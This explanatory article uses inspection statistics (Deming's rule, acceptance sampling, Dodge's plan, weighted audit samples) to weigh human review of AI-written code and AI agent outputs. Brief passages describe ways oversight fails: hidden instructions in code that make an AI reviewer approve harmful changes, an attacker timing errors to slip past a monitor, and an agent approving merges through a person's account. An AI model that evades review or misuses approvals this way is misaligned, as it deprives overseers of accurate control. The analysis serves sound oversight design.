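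The 79.1% is not the share of work that went unreviewed, because a reviewer who reads a good change carefully and approves it the first time leaves no feedback loop. The figure also depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. Codex accounted for 167 of the 364, and 165 of those showed no loop. Without Codex, the share with no loop drops to 62%, and for Copilot alone it was 22%.

Peralta and colleagues describe the pull requests they sampled from as human-reviewed, but many probably had no comments at all. Of the 11,048 they started with, they removed only the 1,249 reviewed solely by bots, whereas Duma and colleagues found no human participation in 84% of a similar collection.

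### Comparing the figures

All the rates in this table are for agent-written or human-written pull requests. "Both kinds" means projects with some of each:

| Study and population | Denominator | Numerator | Period | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, projects with 100 or more stars | 33,596 pull requests | Any review, including by AI | 2025 | 38.6% | – |
| Same | Same | Any human participation | 2025 | 15.9% | – |
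| Same, projects with both kinds | 9,616 by agents, 5,574 by people | Any human participation | 2025 | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, projects with both kinds | Merged, pooled | Any human review | Mid-2025 | Under 50% | About 86% |
| Same | Same | Any human review | February 2026 | About 88% | About 86% |
| Same | Merged, averaged by project | Only the invoker or author | May 2025 to February 2026 | 40.1% | 21.5% |
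| Same | Same | Independent review, invoker as author | Same | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| Same | Same | Independent review, invoker as reviewer | Same | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, five projects | 1,059 by agents, 953 by people | Third-party review or comment | January to June 2025 | 89% | 95% |
| Same | Same | Third-party approval | Same | 35% | 53% |
| Same | Merged only | Third-party approval (calculated) | Same | About 81% | About 64% |
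| Same study, performance fixes | 358 closed fixes | Third-party review or comment | 2025 | 52% | 59% |
| Same | Same | Third-party approval | 2025 | 24% | 41% |
| Peralta and colleagues, projects with 500 or more stars | 364 merged | No observable feedback loop | 2025 | 79.1% | – |

The choice of projects explains a good part of the gaps. Duma and colleagues' figure for agents nearly doubles, from 15.9% to 30.1%, when the sample is limited to projects with both kinds of pull request. Agarwal and colleagues studied only such projects, so 30.1% is the fairer comparison with their figure of just under 50% for mid-2025. Counting only merged changes may explain some of the remaining gap, since it more than doubled the approval rate for agents in Qi and colleagues' five projects. The rise to 88% by February 2026 occurred within one study, so a difference in definitions can't explain it.

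Qi and colleagues define a third-party comment the same way in both samples, but the rate for agents is 89% in the five projects and 52% among the performance fixes. The five projects were chosen because they had the most pull requests from both agents and people, whereas the performance fixes came from a much wider range of projects. The 89% is therefore far from typical of open-source software.

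Similar figures can also measure different things. Reviewers visibly shaped 15.4% of the merged changes that Peralta and colleagues read, close to the 15.9% that Duma and colleagues report for human participation. The match is a coincidence, because a comment of "lgtm" would count towards the 15.9% but not the 15.4%.

### Reviews that leave no trace

A maintainer can read a change, decide that it is fine and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues could not detect these silent reviews, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. If people had silently read a quarter of the 20,621 pull requests with no review on record, human coverage would have been 31% instead of 16%.

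People sometimes reject pull requests without explaining why. Peralta and colleagues found no observable reason for 33.1% of the 353 rejections they read, and Qi and colleagues found none for 61% of rejected performance fixes. Some maintainers may have read the code without recording their reasons, while others may have closed the pull request unread. Maintainers can also postpone a pull request indefinitely after a quick look. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), partly because project records contain little information about when reviewers defer work or what they consider before starting.

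Silent merging is especially common when people merge their own agent's work. Among the performance fixes, Qi and colleagues found 209 that users had merged within an hour of opening them, and 97% of these contained no human text. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, merged a 19-line fix by Codex after four minutes. The fix was supposed to save the results of a calculation for reuse, but the code never stored a value it needed, so the software kept repeating the calculation. The owner may have missed the error while reading the code, or may not have read it at all.

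The record of who merged a change doesn't show whether a person reviewed it, either. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found 54 merged pull requests with automation recorded as the approver. In 33 of them, a person had completed a review before a bot merged the change. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set up the project to merge changes automatically once they passed the tests.

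Traces can also exist without a human reviewer. Duma and colleagues looked for automated accounts by username and removed 588 comments on agents' work that had been wrongly labelled as human. That method wouldn't catch AI-written reviews posted from a maintainer's personal account, like those in crewAI. Counting either kind of comment as human overstates coverage, and no study has measured how far this offsets the undercount from missing traces.

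### Public projects as a guide to companies

A volunteer who maintains an open-source project alone has no colleague to review changes, whereas a company can assign a reviewer and block merges that lack an approval. But a company's engineers may discuss a change in a meeting or a private chat, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

The public samples are also selective. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects that already had pull requests by agents, so their results don't describe projects that avoid agents. They identified agents by signs such as account and branch names, so they probably counted code as human-written when programmers wrote it with AI in their own editors. A company with better records of AI use would count more work as AI-produced, and its review coverage could differ for that reason alone.

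A rise in coverage may not mean that people give the code more attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that they produced more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. This is compatible with the rise in coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found, because they counted pull requests, which can get longer. Suppose people comment once on every pull request instead of every second one, while the average pull request triples in length. Coverage doubles from 50% to 100%, but comments per line fall by a third.

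Manji's study of his own company, Bashi AI, is one of the few that cover a private project. The London startup makes credit-analysis software and has three engineers, including Manji, its technical lead. Until late September 2026, administrators could merge changes without approval, and 127 of 391 merges (32%) had prior approval from an account other than the author's. The company enforced its approval rule from October 3, and all 263 merges into the main version of the code over the next two weeks had such an approval. These counts exclude routine updates by bots.

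A company can therefore reach 100% quickly by changing a setting, which few of the public projects had done. But for 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but GitHub recorded them all as his approvals, and he kept no record of which were which. The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the other two engineers' accounts. Manji had no logs from their computers, so he could not confirm that a person had made those decisions either.

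## Choosing between full review, spot review and none

When Bashi AI began to require an approval for every merge, it had to review many changes that had nothing wrong with them. Reviewing them all is worthwhile if the errors caught would have cost more than the reviews. Under simple assumptions, the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming promoted this all-or-none rule to factories deciding whether to inspect the parts they bought.

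### Deming's all-or-none rule

Let p be the error rate, k₁ the cost of reviewing one output and k₂ the cost of an error that gets through. Suppose for now that reviewers catch every error in the outputs they check. If they check a random share s of all outputs, the expected cost per output is:

s × k₁ + (1 − s) × p × k₂ = p × k₂ + s × (k₁ − p × k₂)

Plotted against s, this is a straight line, so its lowest point is always at one end. If p × k₂ is greater than k₁, each extra review saves money on average, and the cheapest share to review is 100%. If p × k₂ is less than k₁, each extra review loses money on average, and the cheapest share is zero. The break-even error rate is p = k₁/k₂. Deming also counts the cost of replacing a bad item, but the factory pays that whether it finds the fault early or late, so it doesn't affect the choice.

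Suppose it costs a company $2 to have someone check an AI-written reply, and a wrong reply costs $80 in refunds and staff time. The break-even error rate is 2/80, or 2.5%. For 1,000 replies, the expected costs are:

| Policy | 1% errors | 3% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $800 | $2,400 | $4,000 |
| Review half at random | $1,400 | $2,200 | $3,000 |
| Full review | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

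Reviewing half is never the cheapest option.

Deming, in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad* (the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*), describes a television maker that tested every circuit it bought. The engineer in charge thought this made statistics unnecessary. A test cost 30 cents and a faulty circuit cost $30 to replace later, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were faulty. The actual rate was about 1.5 in 10,000. Testing therefore wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits, which was close to a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

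A low error rate can still justify full review if each output has many parts. In another of Deming's examples, a car boot has 70 welded joints and the welder makes one bad joint in 2,100, so about one boot in 30 leaks. An AI-written report with 70 figures and the same error rate per figure would contain an error about 3% of the time. Full review would save money if checking the whole report cost $2 and an error cost $80.

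### What the rule assumes

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four assumptions behind the rule: the factory handles a single part, it tests the finished product before shipping, the product fails that test if and only if the part is defective, and good replacements are available. The second assumption rarely holds for AI replies. A television with a bad circuit fails the factory's test before it ships, but a customer who receives wrong advice may never find out, or may leave without complaining. The company then has to estimate k₂ for errors it never hears about.

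That estimate is difficult even in manufacturing. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula logically unimpeachable but says that damage to a company's reputation dominates the cost of a missed defect and is hard to quantify. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis for a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, adds that analysts can get very different answers by including slightly different costs. Analysts who are unsure may overestimate k₂, which makes full inspection the usual practice. It therefore helps to calculate how far k₂ would have to be wrong to change the decision. At a 1% error rate and $2 a review, full review of AI replies pays only if an error costs more than $200.

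The rule also needs a known and steady p. If p varies but always stays below the break-even rate, no review is still the cheapest policy, and if p always stays above it, full review is. The choice is hard when p moves from one side of the break-even rate to the other. Deming advised a company that bought metal rods to inspect them all and plot the share of defective rods in each batch on a p chart, a graph with limits that show how much variation to expect from chance. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means some inspection, because the factory has to inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is still stable.

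When a material's quality varies widely and its supplier has little reason to improve it, Deming recommends treating it like iron ore and refining all of it before use. A company could similarly have software compare every price in an AI reply with the current price list and correct any that differ.

### Reviewers who miss errors

If reviewers have a detection rate of d, reviewing an output prevents an expected loss of d × p × k₂, and the break-even error rate rises to k₁/(d × k₂). With a detection rate of 0.6, reviewing the AI replies is worthwhile only if their error rate is above 2/(0.6 × 80), or 4.2%.

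This reverses the decision at a 3% error rate. Full review of 1,000 replies now costs $2,960, made up of $2,000 for the reviews and $960 for the 12 errors that reviewers miss. Without review, the company would lose $2,400.

Deming gives an example from a New York bank, where checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500. Checking would therefore break even at one error in 2,000 transactions. The bank made at least one in 1,000, so he recommended checking everything. But he notes that checkers may find only half the errors, or at best two-thirds. If they find half, the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000, and checking may only just pay for itself. For critical work, Deming preferred to have two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare the results. An error would get through only if both made the same mistake.

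A team can apply the corrected rule without knowing d, because it only needs to measure how often its reviewers find errors. They find errors in a share d × p of the outputs they check, and review saves more than it costs if that share is above k₁/k₂. So if k₁/k₂ is 1/40 and people reviewing AI replies find an error less than once in 40 reviews, the reviews cost more than they save. Before the team stops reviewing, though, it should check how many errors its reviewers miss, because better reviewers might find enough errors to justify their cost.

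Wrong rejections raise the break-even rate further. If reviewers reject 2% of good replies and each wrong rejection wastes $10, review costs about 20 cents more per reply and the break-even rate rises from 4.2% to about 4.6%.

### Mood's result

Checking a few outputs from each batch and reviewing the rest only if the sample looks bad can be pointless. In 1943, Alexander Mood published a theorem that shows when this is the case. As Puntel summarises it, the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch.

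This holds when a process is in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of a defect and no dependence between items. Suppose an AI system is known to get 2% of replies wrong, each independently of the others, and people check 50 from a batch of 1,000. The other 950 contain 19 errors on average, whether the reviewers found none or five, because the difference between samples is due to chance. Puntel points out that if all batches are of the same quality, those that pass are no better than those that fail.

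Sampling becomes informative when batches differ. Let X be the number of errors in a batch of N outputs, p the average error rate and n the size of a random sample. The covariance between the errors in the sample and the errors in the rest is:

n(N − n) / (N(N − 1)) × (Var(X) − Np(1 − p))

If the process is stable, the number of errors per batch has a variance of Np(1 − p), and the covariance between errors in the sample and errors in the rest of the batch is zero. If some batches are much worse than others, the variance is larger, and a bad sample is a sign of a bad batch. If every batch contained exactly 20 errors, the covariance would be negative, because finding five in the sample would leave only 15 in the rest.

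Error rates often differ between real batches. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, writes that in his experience a distribution that allows for this variation describes most manufacturing records rather well. The error rate of AI output probably varies too, since companies change models and instructions, and users ask for new things.

### When spot review is cheapest

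Suppose that 80% of batches of 1,000 AI replies have a 1% error rate and 20% have a 10% rate, and nobody can tell which is which in advance. The average is 2.8%, just above the 2.5% break-even rate for perfect reviewers, so the all-or-none rule recommends full review. Sampling is much cheaper:

| Policy | Average cost per batch |
|---|---|
| No review | $2,240 |
| Full review | $2,000 |
| Check 50 at random, then the other 950 if two or more are wrong | $1,210 |
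| Review only the bad batches, if someone could identify them for free | $1,040 |

Under the sampling policy, people review about 30% of the replies on average. The expected error rate in the other 950 replies is 7.6% if the sample has two or more errors and 1.1% if it has fewer. The first rate is above the break-even rate and the second is below it, so the all-or-none rule still applies, and people review all 950 replies in the first case and none in the second.

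This is acceptance sampling, the method Pan proposes for agents' pull requests. A 1961 report from the University of Copenhagen, *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, analyses the same situation with two possible error rates. If both are below the break-even rate, accepting everything without inspection costs least. Sampling can reduce costs only if one rate is below break-even and the other is above it. In the report's plans for large batches, the sample grows with the logarithm of the batch size, so each tenfold increase in batch size adds the same number of checks.

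A sampling plan consists of a sample size and the largest number of errors the team will accept. Puntel's example is a sample of 100 that passes with two errors or fewer. A batch with a 2% error rate has a 68% chance of passing, and one with a 5% error rate has about a 12% chance. Smaller samples are worse at separating good batches from bad ones.

Ready-made sampling plans can mislead people who don't understand what the numbers mean. People often describe a plan by its "acceptable quality limit", which Baudin explains is the worst quality that will pass 95% of the time. A plan with a limit of 1% may pass half of all batches that are 10% defective. Deming objected that Military Standard 105D, a widely used set of plans, didn't account for costs and could cost twice as much as inspecting everything.

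Sampling also adds little when errors are extremely rare. Baudin considers a supplier with three defects in its last million parts. A new delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. The customer would have to inspect 760 of the parts to raise that to 99.9%.

Even if skipping review is the cheapest policy today, the error rate may change. The Copenhagen report notes that a cost-minimising plan without sampling provides no ongoing check on its assumptions. A few reviews each week may cost more than they save by catching errors directly, but they may also reveal that a new model or a changed instruction has raised the error rate.

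Spot review can also be worthwhile because one review improves other outputs. Suppose the instructions for a customer service AI contain an outdated deadline for returns, which makes 2% of its replies wrong. If reviewers check 100 replies at random with a detection rate of 0.6, they have a 70% chance of catching the mistake at least once. With 250 reviews, the chance is 95%. Once somebody corrects the instructions, later replies will give the right deadline even if nobody reviews them, so the first few hundred reviews are far more useful than the next few thousand.

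Limited reviewer capacity is another reason for partial coverage. If full review would be worthwhile but the team can review only 400 of 1,000 replies, it should review the 400 where a review prevents the largest expected loss. Partial coverage can also result from applying the rule separately to different kinds of work. A company might review all 1,000 of its replies about refunds, where 5% are wrong, and none of its 9,000 replies about opening hours, where almost all are right. Its total coverage would then be 10%.

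The straight-line formula also fails when the loss isn't proportional to the number of errors that get through. A customer may forgive one mistake but leave after three, and a regulator may ignore isolated errors but fine a company for a pattern. Suppose 1,000 replies contain 20 errors, and the total loss is $4 times the square of the number that get through. With no review, the loss is $1,600, or $80 per error. Full review costs $2,000. If perfect reviewers check 37.5% of the replies, 12.5 errors get through on average, and the total cost of review and losses is about $1,375.

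### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Batches are a poor fit for an AI system that sends replies all day. For factories with continuous production, the engineer H. F. Dodge published a plan in 1943 that automatically switches between full and spot inspection. According to Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, its aim is to keep the share of defective items in accepted output below a chosen figure. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the procedure, which for AI output would be:

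1. Review every output in order until i in a row contain no error.
2. Then review only a fraction f, chosen at random.
3. As soon as a review finds an error, return to step 1.

The average share reviewed follows from how long each phase lasts. Let q = 1 − p be the chance that an output is correct. Full review lasts for (1 − qⁱ)/(p × qⁱ) outputs on average, because a single error restarts the count. Spot review lasts for 1/(f × p) outputs, because each one has a chance of f × p of being both selected and wrong. Reviewers see all of the first group and a fraction f of the second, so average coverage is:

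f / (f + (1 − f) × qⁱ)

With i = 50 and f = 1/10, and reviewers who catch and correct every error they see, the plan gives:

| Error rate before review | Average coverage | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2.5% | 28% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The error rate after review peaks at about 2.2%, when about 4% of outputs are wrong before review. When more outputs than that are wrong, the plan triggers so much full review that customers receive fewer errors as the AI system gets worse.

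This guarantee depends on a steady error rate within each phase. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that condition, but the limit can be much higher. For example, an AI system might write 50 perfect replies, which ends full review, and then get every reply wrong until a reviewer selects one. On average, nine bad replies would get through in each cycle of 60, or 15%. An ordinary fault is unlikely to follow that pattern, but an attacker who knew when full review had ended could try to produce it.

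When reviewers miss an error, it reaches the customer and also makes full review likely to end sooner. If 5% of outputs contain errors and reviewers catch every error they see, average coverage is 59% and 2.0% of outputs are still wrong after review. If they catch only 60% of those errors, coverage falls to 34% and 4.0% of outputs are still wrong. Low coverage under this plan may mean that reviewers are missing errors, so the team should plant some to check.

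Dodge's plan protects a company against an unnoticed rise in errors, but it usually costs more than the better of full review and no review. If reviewers catch every error in the replies they check, each review costs $2 and each missed error costs $80, then the plan costs $986 per 1,000 replies at a steady 1% error rate, compared with $800 for no review. At a steady 5%, it costs about $2,820, compared with $2,000 for full review. But a company that chose no review and didn't notice a rise to 5% would lose $4,000. A company using the plan also needs enough reviewers for periods when errors are common. If it employs just enough to review 16% of its output, work will pile up when the plan requires 59%.

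### Whether people should stop reading AI-written code

Some software engineers now argue that reading all AI-written code is not worth the effort. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes that AI agents take over the review of routine changes such as bug fixes and updates to outside software. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, that human reviewers delay AI-written code and rubber-stamp it, and that they will find fewer extra defects as agents improve. He notes that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and that a change often waits more than a day for it.

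Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, takes a more moderate position. Two years ago he advised developers to review every line of generated code. He now thinks every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that person doesn't always have to read every line. He argues that how quickly an industry can stop reading depends on the cost of checking work nobody has read and the cost of undoing a failure that the checks miss. The second cost is close to k₂. Osmani discloses that he helps build a tool that writes code. He and two colleagues on the Claude Code team, quoted by Willison (2026), call "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with a change and which check could catch it.

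The break-even rule can test this argument if it counts only the errors that AI review leaves behind. Suppose 10% of code changes have a fault, each fault that gets through costs $1,000, and a human review costs $30 and catches 60% of the remaining faults. Whether that review is worth doing depends on how many faults the AI reviewer has already caught:

| Share of faults the AI reviewer catches | Changes still faulty | Expected loss a human review prevents | Worth $30? |
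|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $60 | Yes |
| 40% | 6% | $36 | Yes |
| 80% | 2% | $12 | No |

So if AI reviewers are good enough, Monperrus's conclusion follows, and the all-or-none rule supports stopping human review of such changes, except for a small sample to check that nothing has changed. His point about rubber-stamping also fits the formula. A careless approval takes a reviewer seconds, but the change can wait a day for it. If the delay costs $30 and the reviewer catches 5% of faults, review pays only when more than 60% of changes are faulty. But a team could also respond by improving its reviews.

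The evidence on how many faults AI reviewers catch is weak. Monperrus presents no new measurements and relies partly on SWE-bench, a test in which the best agents resolve more than 80% of real software issues. Those issues had already been found and described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. In a longer draft, Monperrus calls for a direct comparison of agents and people on changes with known defects, and concedes that until then, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence". He also proposes that teams track the share of planted or confirmed defects that an agent detects and the share that reaches users despite its approval, which are the figures needed for the table.

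Osmani cites an Anthropic analysis of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. Osmani says most of these bugs had got past careful people, so this is good evidence for adding AI review. It is weaker evidence for removing human review, because the analysis left out the bugs that people had caught, and the AI reviewer might have missed some of those.

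#### Correlated errors

An AI reviewer may miss the faults an AI author tends to make, especially if both use the same model. In the example, this could reduce the AI reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 40% and make human review worthwhile again. Deming's bank relied on two clerks being unlikely to make the same mistake, and two copies of one model don't offer the same protection. Monperrus acknowledges the risk and suggests requiring several agents, built on different models, to agree before a change goes ahead, as well as using specialised models for security. These remedies are reasonable, but his longer draft lists shared blind spots between models as a question that still needs experiments.

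Correlation between what AI and human reviewers miss has the opposite effect. If the faults that an AI reviewer misses are also the hardest for people to see, a person might catch 30% of them instead of 60%. With 6% of changes still faulty, a human review would prevent an expected loss of only $18, which is less than the $30 it costs. A team should therefore measure how many faults people catch after AI review, rather than how many they catch on their own.

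Attackers can also hide instructions in a comment or variable name that persuade an AI reviewer to approve harmful code. Monperrus says nobody has fully solved this. The reviewer's average catch rate doesn't measure this risk, because attackers will look for whatever the reviewer misses. A project that accepts code from strangers therefore has a stronger reason to keep human review than a company whose own staff and agents write all its code.

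#### Rare and very costly failures

An average loss of $1,000 per fault may leave out a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose one fault in 100 costs $300,000, for example by exposing customers' data. The average cost of a fault is then $3,990. Even if AI review catches 80% of faults, a human review that catches 60% of the rest will prevent an expected loss of $48, so it is worth paying $30 for.

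The team would probably not learn this from its own records. With 2% of changes still faulty after AI review, only one change in 5,000 would cause such a disaster. A team that merged 1,000 changes without human review would have an 82% chance of seeing none, and might conclude that it had been right to stop human review.

Reserving human review for high-risk changes, as Monperrus proposes, deals with much of this if the team can identify them. Code that handles payments or passwords is easy to mark in advance, but a harmless-looking configuration change that takes down the whole service is harder to recognise. The team should therefore also check a random sample of the changes it has labelled low-risk. It can also reduce k₂ directly by releasing changes to a few users first and making them easy to reverse. Comparing average costs is the wrong test when a loss would destroy the company, and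 paying for more review than the formula recommends may then be sensible.

#### Lost understanding

Review also teaches people how the software works, a benefit the formula leaves out. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. He concludes that handing review to machines is a weaker answer than it sounds. A review that costs $30 and prevents $12 of expected losses is still worth doing if the knowledge it spreads is worth more than $18.

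Monperrus replies that agents can explain each change and update the documentation whenever someone merges code, and that this is more reliable than hoping a busy colleague will leave a useful comment. He accepts that teams could lose informal conversation and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring. Good explanations would help only if people read them, and he offers no evidence that developers who do can repair the system as well as those who reviewed its code.

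As review coverage rises, each additional review probably adds less valuable understanding. If nobody has read the payment code, the first few reviews could save hours during a failure, but one more review teaches little once three engineers know the code well. This favours spot review even where the all-or-none rule recommends none. A team could have at least two people regularly review some changes to each important part of the system and let AI agents review the rest.

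## Drawing a sample weighted by risk or value

A team that can review only 400 of the 10,000 payments its AI agent makes each month wants to stop the most expensive mistakes and also learn how often the agent goes wrong. Reviewing the 400 largest payments would achieve only the interception. Drawing 400 at random would give a fair estimate but miss most of the large payments. A weighted sample does a reasonable job of both:

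1. Sort the outputs into groups by how much harm an error could do.
2. Review every output in the top group.
3. Give every other output an inclusion probability, which is a chance of selection fixed in advance, and keep it above zero.
4. Let a random number generator make the selection, and record the group, inclusion probability and result of each review.

Suppose the team splits its 400 reviews like this:

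| Size of payment | Payments | Total value | Reviewed | Inclusion probability | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9,000 | $450,000 | 100 | 1/90 | 2 |
| $1,000 | 900 | $900,000 | 200 | 2/9 | 6 |
| $20,000 | 100 | $2,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 | $3,350,000 | 400 | | 11 |

Review coverage is 4% of payments and 66% of their value.

Financial auditors follow similar rules. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), published by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, requires auditors who sample to give every item a chance of selection. In statistical sampling, they must also know what that chance is. They therefore can't use "haphazard" selection for a statistical sample, since picking items without a system leaves each item's chance of selection unknown.

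The standard also allows auditors to project results only to the group they sampled. If the team never reviewed a $50 payment, it would know nothing about 90% of its payments, however many of the others it checked. (Samples with no random part need other methods.)

The team should record inclusion probabilities when it draws the sample, because they are hard to reconstruct later. If a manager doubles the number of $1,000 payments under review halfway through the month, payments before and after the change have different probabilities, and no one will be able to tell that from the final totals.

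### Recovering the overall error rate

Reviewers found 11 errors in 400 payments, or 2.75%. That is a poor estimate for all 10,000, because three-quarters of the reviews went to the 10% of payments worth $1,000 or more. To correct for this, the team divides each error by its inclusion probability. An error in a $50 payment counts as 90 errors, one in a $1,000 payment as 4.5, and one in a $20,000 payment as itself:

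2 × 90 + 6 × 4.5 + 3 × 1 = 210

The estimated error rate is therefore 2.1%. In general, the estimated number of errors is Σyᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed outputs, where πᵢ is the inclusion probability of output i and yᵢ is 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

The estimate is unbiased but can vary widely from sample to sample. The total would have been 120 if reviewers had found one error among the $50 payments instead of two, and 300 if they had found three. The Wilson interval for two errors in 100 reviews runs from about 0.55% to 7.0%, so the $50 payments alone could contain about 50 to 630 errors.

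The same reviews give a much steadier estimate of the money involved. If each error makes the whole payment wrong, yᵢ becomes the size of the payment, and the estimate is $9,000 + $27,000 + $60,000 = $96,000. One more error among the $50 payments would add only $4,500.

Reviewing the sampled payments before they go out also protects money. Reviewers catch only 11 of the estimated 210 errors, but those 11 account for $66,100 of the estimated $96,000 in error, or 69%.

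Reweighting corrects for which payments people reviewed, but not for errors they missed. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors in every group, the true figure would be about 350, not 210.

Missing records can also distort the result. If reviewers can't judge a selected payment because its log has disappeared, they may be tempted to pick another. IAASA tells auditors to count an item as an error if they have no other way to check it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets out sampling methods for audits of EU spending programmes, lets auditors replace or exclude such items in exceptional cases. IAASA's rule is safer for AI systems because the same fault may both cause a wrong payment and stop the system from logging it. If many logs are missing, the team could publish the estimate under both rules.

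### Neyman allocation

How to split the 400 reviews depends on what the team wants to estimate. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a formula for the split that gives the most precise overall estimate:

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / ΣNₕSₕ

Here n is the total number of reviews, nₕ is the number for group h, Nₕ is the number of outputs in that group, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity within it. Groups get more reviews if they are larger or their outputs vary more. If every payment in a group were correct, one review would be enough to describe it.

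For counting errors, the standard deviation Sₕ is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is the group's error rate. The error rates in the example are 2%, 3% and 3%, so the standard deviations are similar (0.14, 0.17 and 0.17) and each group's share of the reviews is roughly proportional to its number of payments. The $50 payments get 352 reviews, the $1,000 payments get 43 and the $20,000 payments get five.

To estimate an amount of money, the team multiplies each standard deviation by the size of the payment. The formula then allocates 245 reviews to the $20,000 payments, but there are only 100 of those payments. The team reviews all 100 and applies the formula again to the other 300 reviews, which gives 87 for the $50 payments and 213 for the $1,000 payments.

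Assuming those error rates, the approximate 95% margins are:

| Reviews of $50 / $1,000 / $20,000 payments | Number of errors (estimate 210) | Money in error (estimate $96,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 200 / 100 | ±250 | ±$22,000 |
| 352 / 43 / 5 (Neyman, for errors) | ±140 | ±$295,000 |
| 87 / 213 / 100 (Neyman, for money) | ±260 | ±$22,000 |
| 400 drawn at random from all payments | ±140 | ±$340,000 |

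The team's split is almost ideal for estimating money but poor for counting errors. A margin of 250 on an estimate of 210 errors is useful only as a warning, because the range extends below zero and the number of errors can't be negative. To reduce the margin to 100, the team would have to review about 600 of the $50 payments instead of 100.

Neyman's split is hardly better than a simple random sample for estimating the number of errors, because the three error rates are so close. It would help more if one group had far more errors than another.

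The formula also needs each group's standard deviation before anyone draws the sample, so teams usually estimate it from last month's results or a small pilot. If the pilot finds no errors in a group, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns that group no reviews, even though it may contain errors. Setting a minimum number of reviews for every group prevents this.

### Monetary-unit sampling

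Auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, in which they choose individual dollars at random and examine the payment each one belongs to. A $1,000 payment is therefore 20 times as likely to be examined as a $50 payment.

Horgan describes how auditors usually draw the sample. The auditor lists the payments with a running total of their value, then divides the grand total by the number of selections to get the sampling interval. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first interval and selects one dollar per interval from there.

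With 400 selections from $3,350,000, the interval is $8,375. Each $20,000 payment is more than twice that, so it contains at least two of the selected dollars. About 239 of the 400 selections would fall in those 100 payments, so the team would review only about 261 different payments.

Under the European Commission's rules, auditors avoid this waste by examining every item larger than the interval, then calculating a new interval for the rest. In the example, 300 selections remain for $1,350,000, so the new interval is $4,500. A $1,000 payment then has a 1,000/4,500, or 2/9, chance of selection, and a $50 payment has a 1/90 chance. These are the same inclusion probabilities as in the team's original split.

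A team whose payments come in thousands of different sizes therefore doesn't need groups below the top one. A $730 payment would have a chance of 730/4,500, or 16%, of being drawn.

To project the errors below the top group, the auditor multiplies the fraction of each payment that was wrong by the interval, $4,500. If a $1,000 payment should have been $900, a tenth of it was wrong, and it projects to $450. Eight payments that were entirely wrong project to 8 × $4,500 = $36,000, whatever their size. Adding the $60,000 found in the top group gives $96,000 again.

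The method is good at finding payments that are too large but bad at finding ones that are too small. If the agent pays a supplier $50 instead of $5,000, the error is serious, but the payment has only a 1/90 chance of selection. A refund that the agent wrongly refused has a value of zero, so it can never be selected. The Commission's rules put items with zero or negative values in a separate population. A team could also sample refusals separately, weighted by the amount the customer asked for.

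Taking dollars at regular intervals can also bias the sample if the list of payments has a repeating pattern. IAASA warns auditors to check that the interval doesn't coincide with such a pattern. Shuffling the payments before adding them up removes the problem.

### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose reviewers had found nothing wrong in the 100 payments of $50. The reweighted estimate for that group would be zero, and so would its standard error, because the formula uses the variation between reviewed payments and there would be none. But reviewing 100 payments isn't enough to be certain that all 9,000 are correct.

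The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. If n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. With an error rate of p, the chance that all n outputs are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 clean reviews the limit is 3%, so the $50 payments could still contain about 270 errors.

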